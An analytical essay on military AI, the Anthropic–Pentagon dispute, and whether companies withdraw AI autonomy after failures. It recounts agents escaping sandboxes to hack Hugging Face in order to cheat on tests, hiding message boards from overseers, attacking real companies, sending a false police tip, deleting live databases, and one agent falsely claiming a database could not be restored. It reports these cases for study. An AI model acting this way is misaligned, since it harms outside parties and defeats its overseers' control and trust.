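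Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed it. That could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or, as Breaking Defense pointed out, that officials had waived the review for any that did. By August 2023 an official had said that the department had begun using the revised process but that the details were classified (DefenseScoop, 2023).

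The rules may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, it gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued in July for a more modest update to the definitions. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it or what a new version of the directive would exempt.

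The organisation around these weapons has grown quickly too. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected it to hasten decisions about which weapons could kill without a person involved. By August 2025 Replicator had delivered only hundreds of systems, so ordinary delays made the rollout somewhat more gradual. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A command with its own deadlines gives some officers a direct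 interest in fielding autonomous weapons soon, though it won't necessarily skip tests.

### Anthropic's two limits

In its dispute with the department, Anthropic tried to hold back one of these steps by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them do many things it forbids ordinary customers to do, including some offensive cyber operations, but it did not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

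Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI made practices possible that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote the existing laws. The department argued that elected leaders and the military, not a company, should decide how to use lawful weapons. That is a serious argument, because nobody elected Anthropic, and an officer can't plan an operation around a supplier's possible objections.

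On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. As in the commercial race, one company's limit lasts only while customers have no good substitute.

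Other developers accepted broader terms. OpenAI announced its own agreement within about a day of the deadline. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but agreed not to use them to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't generally require such control, so this excludes less than it seems to. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes wouldn't weaken it. OpenAI also limits its models to the cloud, which may be the firmer protection, because a drone whose communications are jammed can't reach a model in a data centre. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that became public.

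Axios reported in February that xAI, the developer of Grok, had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. The Information reported in April that Google's agreement states that its AI should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no veto over lawful operations.

The courts have disagreed about Anthropic's exclusion. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the department had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The order also says the government was still discussing work with Anthropic's Mythos model after the designation, which was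 hard to reconcile with fear of sabotage.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of each new version of Claude as a way to "manipulate" what the model does, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson objected that Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly, and that its replacement would now have to agree to the department's demands or risk the same label.

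The second designation remains in force. Vincent reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because the court has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

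The Anthropic case complicates the claim that commanders' wish for predictable weapons will slow autonomy. Both Anthropic and the Pentagon wanted predictability, but only Anthropic's version required less autonomy. Anthropic thought an unpredictable model should not control weapons, while the Pentagon wanted a model whose supplier couldn't restrict it. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the judges had called the model unpredictable and a black box at an earlier hearing.

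### Planning and office work

The dispute was about what a contract would allow, and it isn't evidence that any army has put a chatbot in charge of a weapon. General-purpose models mostly help the military sort intelligence, plan and write. The best-known American planning system is Maven, Palantir software that combines images, video and reports so that staff can find and choose targets. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that an Army unit using Maven had about 20 people doing targeting work that had needed about 2,000 during the Iraq war.

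A targeting system isn't an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 if a person approves every strike. But approval fatigue can leave that person contributing little to the decision. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 quoted intelligence officers who said they had spent about 20 seconds on each suspected militant marked by an AI system called Lavender before authorising a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check every target independently. If the officers' account is right, most of the decision moved to the software even though officers still had to approve each strike.

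Planning systems can also change in large steps when the model they use is replaced. The Pentagon moved Maven from Claude to other models within months. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) cites an official who said that about 90% of all the Pentagon's classified work with Claude had moved by September. The official also said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Staff who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong had to learn how the new models fail, and a faster model leaves them less time to notice errors.

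Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes such changes routine. Under it, suppliers should make their latest models available to the department within 30 days of public release. The strategy also includes a project to develop agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The department and its cloud providers test each new model version before approving it, but a month is little time to find faults that appear only after weeks of use.

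The Pentagon has adopted AI agents for office work much more slowly. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could do the work of four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the department's platform for everyday AI, could not read the official's inbox, and the official could not build agents on it. That was one person's experience, and a Pentagon team was already teaching sailors to build agents in July. But the department had demanded "all lawful uses" of a model in war before letting it read some of its own officials' email. Network security rules limited access here more than any rule about AI did.

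### China

China's armed forces say their goal is "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI throughout. An October 2025 Reuters investigation of research papers, patents and procurement records found that the military wanted AI for drone swarms, target recognition and planning. In one example, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a system built on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Chinese state television said in January 2026 that one soldier could control more than 200 drones.

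The patents, tenders and broadcasts don't show how much autonomy Chinese units use. A patent describes an idea, a tender describes what an army wants to buy, and a broadcast may be meant to impress foreign viewers. Reuters could not establish whether all the products existed. There are also signs of caution. Chinese officials have promised to keep people in control of weapons, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Chinese defence experts have also questioned in their own journals whether AI is trustworthy enough for combat, which suggests that the West isn't alone in wanting predictable weapons.

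Uncertainty about what a rival has deployed adds to the pressure to automate. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint between companies may fail when each sees the other's progress too late, and armies see far less of each other's progress than companies do. An American planner who can't tell a demonstration from a deployed weapon may assume the worst, and a Chinese planner who watches the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command has reason to do the same.

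### What the battlefield teaches researchers

A commander can observe a step in autonomy that is hidden from others who might learn from it about AI in general. She may know that a recognition program fails in fog, but the results are secret because an enemy could use them. The developer may not see them either. According to the San Francisco court, Anthropic couldn't see the department's prompts to Claude or how the department used the answers. The version of Claude for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. Anthropic also couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. It would have learned of any bad behavior by Claude in a military system only if the department chose to disclose it.

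Even a complete record from Ukraine would be of limited use. A program that keeps a camera pointed at a truck has no plans, so it can't pretend to cooperate while waiting for more power. Ten thousand successful attacks would show that it tracks trucks well, but would be almost no evidence about how a general-purpose model would behave in charge of an autonomous military, the case that worried Clymer.

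War also makes bad behaviour by AI systems hard to recognise. When a drone hits the wrong vehicle, the cause might be a decoy, a damaged camera, an outdated map or a software fault, and the wreck is usually behind enemy lines. When an office agent pays the wrong supplier, there is a record that somebody has time to check.

Researchers could learn more from planning systems, because these run general-purpose models that make recommendations over many weeks. Staff could compare a model's recommendations with what later proved true, and look for a pattern that ordinary error doesn't explain. But researchers would need security clearances, access to the logs, and permission to warn other developers about what they found.

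## Whether autonomy is taken back after failures

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour improves safety only if somebody acts on it. If the plumber finds that her assistant has paid the wrong supplier, she can take back the bank login, lower the spending limit, or carry on as before. Increasing autonomy gradually relies on her doing one of the first two. Companies had to make the same choice after several failures in 2025 and 2026, and some published enough detail to show what they did.

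### Granted access and taken access

An agent's access can jump because a person grants it more, or because the agent gets around a restriction. If the plumber gives her assistant the bank login, she knows she has done so. But if the assistant finds the login in an old email and uses it, its listed permissions still include only mail, so reviewing them won't show her that it can now get into the bank account.

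Access that an AI system takes for itself is also harder to withdraw than access it was given. The plumber can change one password to cancel a login she gave the assistant. But if the assistant found its own way in, she first has to work out what it accessed and whether it left itself another way in.

In some cases, nobody decided to grant the agent access, but it didn't have to break through any safeguard to get it. For example, an owner may forbid an action but leave the credential for it working, or a technician may leave a connection open by mistake.

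### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments meant to have no internet access, though it had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents exploited previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of machines. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

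The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grading software required more, so the break-in did not raise their scores. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who said the agent had cheated and had not "gone rogue". This fairly describes the motive, but a willingness to hack a company to cheat on a test is the sort of disposition that a gradual increase in autonomy should expose early.

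The problem showed early, several times. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other in a shared software service. An internal team noticed some of the messages in late May, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were misusing the same service, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The service crashed on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it knew about. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

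OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July crash did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. So the people deciding whether to continue did not have information their colleagues had seen six weeks earlier. The agents also did little to hide their actions. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. OpenAI already used software to monitor agents' reasoning in other work, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

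OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about other activity, eleven days after its agents had reached the internet. The next day it connected the agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had already made public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

This time OpenAI took back a great deal of autonomy. It blocked the test, cut off network access for that part of its research systems, and stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes this pause as narrower than it sounds because it lasted two weeks, though OpenAI also held back its largest planned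 training run. By 26 August some research was "slowly resuming" under new controls, but the largest run was still on hold. If staff who receive a severe alert can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should now pause the activity.

The clean-up shows how hard it is to withdraw access that agents have taken. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. The earlier clean-up had wiped the message board, but agents running on a model trained while the board existed built another within days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access. OpenAI could cancel a credential in minutes, but removing a habit that a model had learned in training required retraining the model or shutting it down.

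### Anthropic's tests on the live internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The outside partner that built the tests had left the internet connection open by mistake, and Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access.

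In the worst case, as Anthropic described it in September, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model attacked outside accounts but stopped once it realised they were real. It may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns started from points in the same episode.

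Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident. That incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped higher-risk training for several weeks. Both sets of tests were running again and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers must now run hacking tests without internet access by default and check the isolation before each test. Anthropic also added software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person.

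The models had improved less than the containment. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network. Still, these results justify relying more on the new barriers than on the models' good behaviour.

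Both companies changed their explanations as they investigated. Anthropic first called its incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that Claude had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The explanation affects what a company withdraws, since a company that blames a badly configured test will repair the test and run the same model again.

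In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as it then normally did in hacking tests. The model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests.

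### The false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder behaviour. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee requirement to reach data, and got around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

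The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in an automated process that performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a tip. It claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The instructions had ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions". The model had access to the form because nobody had thought to exclude it, whereas the models that got around tokens, fees and tool limits took access they had not been given.

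On 28 September, Anthropic found the fake murder tip that its AI model had sent to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. It told the police nine days later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police system had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator, and that the police found no sign of a breach. The failure was clear and did almost no damage, which made it an ideal early warning, but nobody at Anthropic or in Philadelphia knew about it for ten weeks.

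Anthropic shut down the process that had failed and also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It set a condition for restoring access instead of a date, which better suits a gradual increase in autonomy, although Anthropic itself decides when the condition is met.

### Deleted databases and an outage

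In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. The agent already had the access it needed to delete the database, and his instruction was the only safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating the databases that agents use during development from the live ones, and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

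The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in part of China the previous December. The agent had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Amazon has a point about the permissions, but an engineer working by hand would probably have hesitated before deleting the environment.

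In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the agent had run into a credential problem during a routine task, found a token in an unrelated file and used it. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups too. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but it allowed far more. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions take effect only after a delay.

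| Case | How the agent got its access | Time to detection | What changed | Access restored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Took it by exploiting flaws | 11 days after it reached the internet | OpenAI stopped the test, the model and some training | Partly, within about five weeks |
| Anthropic's partner tests | A connection left open by mistake | Up to seven months | Anthropic paused hacking tests and riskier training | Mostly, within about a month of disclosure |
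| False police tip | Instructions that didn't exclude it | 72 days | Anthropic cut live internet access in internal evaluations | When Anthropic trusts its monitoring |
| Replit | Granted, but a user's instruction forbade the action | Within a day | Replit separated development from live data | The agent stayed on sale |
| Amazon | Granted through an engineer's permissions | At once, as the service failed | Amazon required peer review for access to live systems | The agent stayed in use |
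| PocketOS | Took it by using a token it found | Almost at once | Railway delayed deletions | The agent stayed on sale |

People noticed quickly when an agent broke something they were using. When an agent damaged only a stranger's systems, or did no visible damage, the failure took between eleven days and seven months to detect. Expanding autonomy in small steps depends on catching mild failures, which companies seem to find last.

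### Why reversal might become harder

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives general reasons to expect people to lose the ability to take autonomy back. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. An institution that replaces people with cheaper and better AI gains an advantage, so its competitors have to follow. The people it replaces lose income and bargaining power, and eventually fewer of them know how to do the work. These losses also spread, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their money to influence the state. In this account, no AI has to seize power for people to reach a point where they dislike the result but may no longer be able to change it.

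Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, predicts that people will accept a continuous loss of control because they want the benefits. He expects that they mostly won't want to reverse course, whereas Kulveit and colleagues mainly worry that they will be unable to. He is also much less troubled by the prospect than Kulveit and colleagues are.

The laboratory cases are evidence that competition does not yet make it impossible to take autonomy back. OpenAI says its response brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research", and it accepted them while rivals were close behind. Anthropic had reversed some steps before any of its incidents became public. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model started gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged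 over 10% of the environments in use. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features.

But haste had helped cause the problems. By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't blame competition for this, though it wants companies and government to coordinate to prevent a race to the bottom.

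The companies also withdrew autonomy in one place while extending it in another. In August, with some of its internal training still paused, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. That month, OpenAI made it easier for Codex users to hand approvals to another AI. These decisions may be consistent, because the customer products have safeguards that the tests lacked. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that auto mode would have blocked two of its three main incidents, but a programmer who had stopped approving commands would have been relying on it in the third as well.

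None of the accidents at the three businesses led the vendor to withdraw its agent. Two months after the deletion, Replit raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion, and Lemkin kept building applications with Replit. The Financial Times reported that Amazon kept encouraging its developers to use AI, with a target of 80% using it for coding every week. This fits Barnett's prediction well, since the users had seen what could go wrong and still wanted the product.

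These cases are a weaker test of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Their theory is compatible with companies repairing agents after obvious accidents, since people will trust a repaired agent with more work. A better test would compare what an agent is allowed to do a year after a failure with what it was allowed to do the day before. If its permissions are wider and fewer people could take over its work, the accident has delayed the loss of control without reversing it. Most of the cases are too recent for that comparison, though Replit's suggests that a public failure need not slow adoption for long.

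### Customers and lasting restrictions

Defenders of a market-led approach reply that customers leave unsafe products, so companies have to withdraw risky features to survive. There is some evidence of caution. In VentureBeat's surveys, far fewer organisations allowed or planned unreviewed changes to live systems in August 2026 than in July, when the Hugging Face break-in became public. The break-in may have prompted this fall, though differences in who answered may explain part of it. Many companies have also paused or abandoned pilot projects with agents, usually without news coverage.

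Customers can punish only failures that they see and that affect them. Hugging Face was not a customer for OpenAI's hacking test and the Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic, so neither had a purchase to cancel. When a company deploys AI internally, the pressure to withdraw autonomy has to come from staff, regulators, the courts or embarrassment. OpenAI's responses to two failures suggest that embarrassment matters a good deal. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of its internal software, and it resumed testing two days later. When it learned that the agents had broken into another company, it shut down the model. The second failure was also much more serious, so embarrassment doesn't explain the whole difference.

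The reply is stronger on what happened after the incidents. AISI's default, Replit's separate databases, Amazon's peer review and Railway's delay are real restrictions that don't depend on anyone remembering the accident. But most of them limit what an agent can reach or how much it can destroy, and still let it work just as long without supervision. Companies seem more willing to reduce an agent's access than its autonomy, probably because a better barrier costs them less than a person who approves every action. Limiting the potential damage does make the next step smaller, but it doesn't give anyone more time to observe it.

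### The cases that never became public

These incidents are not a representative sample of failures. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed a break-in, and even then its first search missed one incident in four. A company that has never searched has nothing to report, so outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that has had no incidents. OpenAI rightly limits its claim to known cases when it calls the Hugging Face incident the most severe of its kind that it has "identified".

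Published accounts probably make withdrawal look more common than it is. Companies that announce a failure usually announce a remedy too, while those that changed nothing have little reason to write about it. Disclosure also drew European investigators to OpenAI and Anthropic, which may discourage other companies from disclosing. But the record also omits many ordinary cases in which the ramp worked, because an office manager who disconnects an agent from the company mailbox after a bad week doesn't publish a report. OpenAI's earlier pause on internal use of its long-running model is public only because the company chose to describe it.

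Companies also influence how much outsiders can examine in the cases they do disclose. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported. That period excludes the 27 June decision to let the run continue, which is better evidence of whether a warning stops the next step than anything the agents did afterwards. Anthropic has promised METR wider access, including to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

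## Company policies and laws that limit each step

Replit, Amazon and Railway changed their rules only after an agent had broken something. A regulator can instead specify in advance what an AI system may do at each stage and what has to happen before it moves to the next. Utah did this in 2026 for an app that prescribes acne treatments.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

The app, from a New York company called Nolla Health, takes pictures of a patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates how severe the acne is, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions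 itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample each week. (Sunil counts prescriptions instead of patients, which would end the early stages sooner, because the pilot includes refills.)

Each step is small because the AI can choose only from approved topical treatments and severe cases go to a human doctor.

We can calculate the chance that a physician encounters at least one serious error the same way as for the ten-step ramp, counting each reviewed prescription as a step.

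| Rate of serious errors | Chance of meeting one in 100 cases | Chance of meeting one in 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% |

So the first stage will probably expose an AI that often makes bad mistakes, but not one that rarely does. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one in 34 after 100 clean cases, and one in 167 after 500. The chances in the table are lower if the physician misses some errors.

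The weekly sample is even weaker. Suppose the app issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician reads 20. If one prescription in 1,000 has a serious error, she would need 50 weeks on average to find the first one, and by then the app would have made about ten such errors. A patient whose face swells up would complain much sooner, so the sample matters mainly for errors that patients can't notice.

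Utah also bases the stages on the number of patients rather than weeks. Acne creams often take two or three months to work, so a popular app could reach its 500th patient before anyone knew whether the first 100 had got better.

Still, Nolla can't skip a stage just to stay ahead of a competitor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the company provide only the services in its proposal and requires every party, including the state's licensing division, to sign any change. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't grant such an agreement alone, because the agency that regulates the profession must sign too. A competitor in Utah that wanted to drop the physician's review would have to persuade the same kind of officials. The agreement also forbids Nolla to disclaim liability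 for harm that the AI's outputs cause, which makes skipping checks less profitable.

Competitors don't all go through the same stages. Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, made its own agreement with Utah in January. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and about 10% of prescriptions after that. Counting by class makes sense for a long drug list, since correct renewals of blood-pressure pills may reveal little about how the AI handles antidepressants. In June, the office's page on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* still listed the pilot in its first phase, in which a practitioner authorises every request.

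The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had heard about the Doctronic agreement only after it was made. Nolla worked with the board before launching, so Utah seems to have learned from one pilot before starting the next. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, noted that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and raised the still-open question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

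### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers don't need a licence before their staff start using a new model. The nearest equivalent is a safety framework, a document in which a developer names dangerous capabilities and promises safeguards for any model that has them.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers some steps that a list of product releases would miss. It applies to agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones, and to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. In AI self-improvement, one of the framework's main categories, a model counts as "High" if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means roughly that AI research is fully automated, and OpenAI would then have to "halt further development" until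 it had specified adequate safeguards. Long-range autonomy is only a research category, which means OpenAI studies it but hasn't set a level at which it must act.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second when it could replace any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost. For models at these levels, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use as well as public release.

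Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is met if the company observes or expects the speed-up. In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not because of what its current models had done. A threshold that counts expectations leaves more time to react, which helps when reviews are slower than research.

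The limits in all three frameworks depend mostly on what a model can do. None sets a general limit on how many actions an agent may take without approval, or on which credentials it may hold. A company could stay below every threshold and still give an old model control of its training computers. OpenAI's clause about changes in deployment comes closest to covering that case, but it lets OpenAI decide which changes are significant.

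### What a careless rival changes

Each company's framework also accounts for competition. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". It must first confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the rival's.

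Google DeepMind recommends certain safeguards for the whole industry and says its own adoption of them "may depend on whether" others adopt similar ones. It attaches fewer conditions than OpenAI does.

Anthropic went further in February, dropping its 2023 promise to pause training unilaterally if its safeguards weren't ready. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

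A reasonable argument for these clauses is that one more model with decent filters adds little danger if anyone can already download a model that gives good instructions for making a pathogen.

The argument is much weaker for agents that misbehave on their own. A rival's badly controlled agent doesn't make a company's own agent any safer. If two companies' internal agents each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%, almost twice the chance with one company. Such misbehavior is also the danger that a gradual increase in autonomy is meant to reveal, so companies should be most reluctant to use the clauses when this is the risk.

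OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can loosen its safeguards in one round, but there may be several rounds. Suppose the most careless company checks half of its agents' work, and the others cut their checks from 90% to 55% in response. The others now work faster, which gives the careless company a reason to cut its checks again.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

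On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken several steps without waiting for anyone else. The best known is that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the delay.

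Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, meet a higher standard. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company also restricted its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. This restriction is closer to a gradual increase than the other measures are, because people can watch the model work while its access is still limited. Amodei added that he could extend the training delay if safety and security hadn't improved enough by January.

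The third measure is a 14-day wait after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model in research that makes future models more capable. The wording lets staff use it for other work, including safety research, so they can observe it before using it to help build its successor. But some faults take much longer than two weeks to discover, as the false police tip did.

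Amodei bases his case for acting on the claim that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the odds are fixed, as if building AI meant "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice". Time spent on these precautions should therefore lower the risk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

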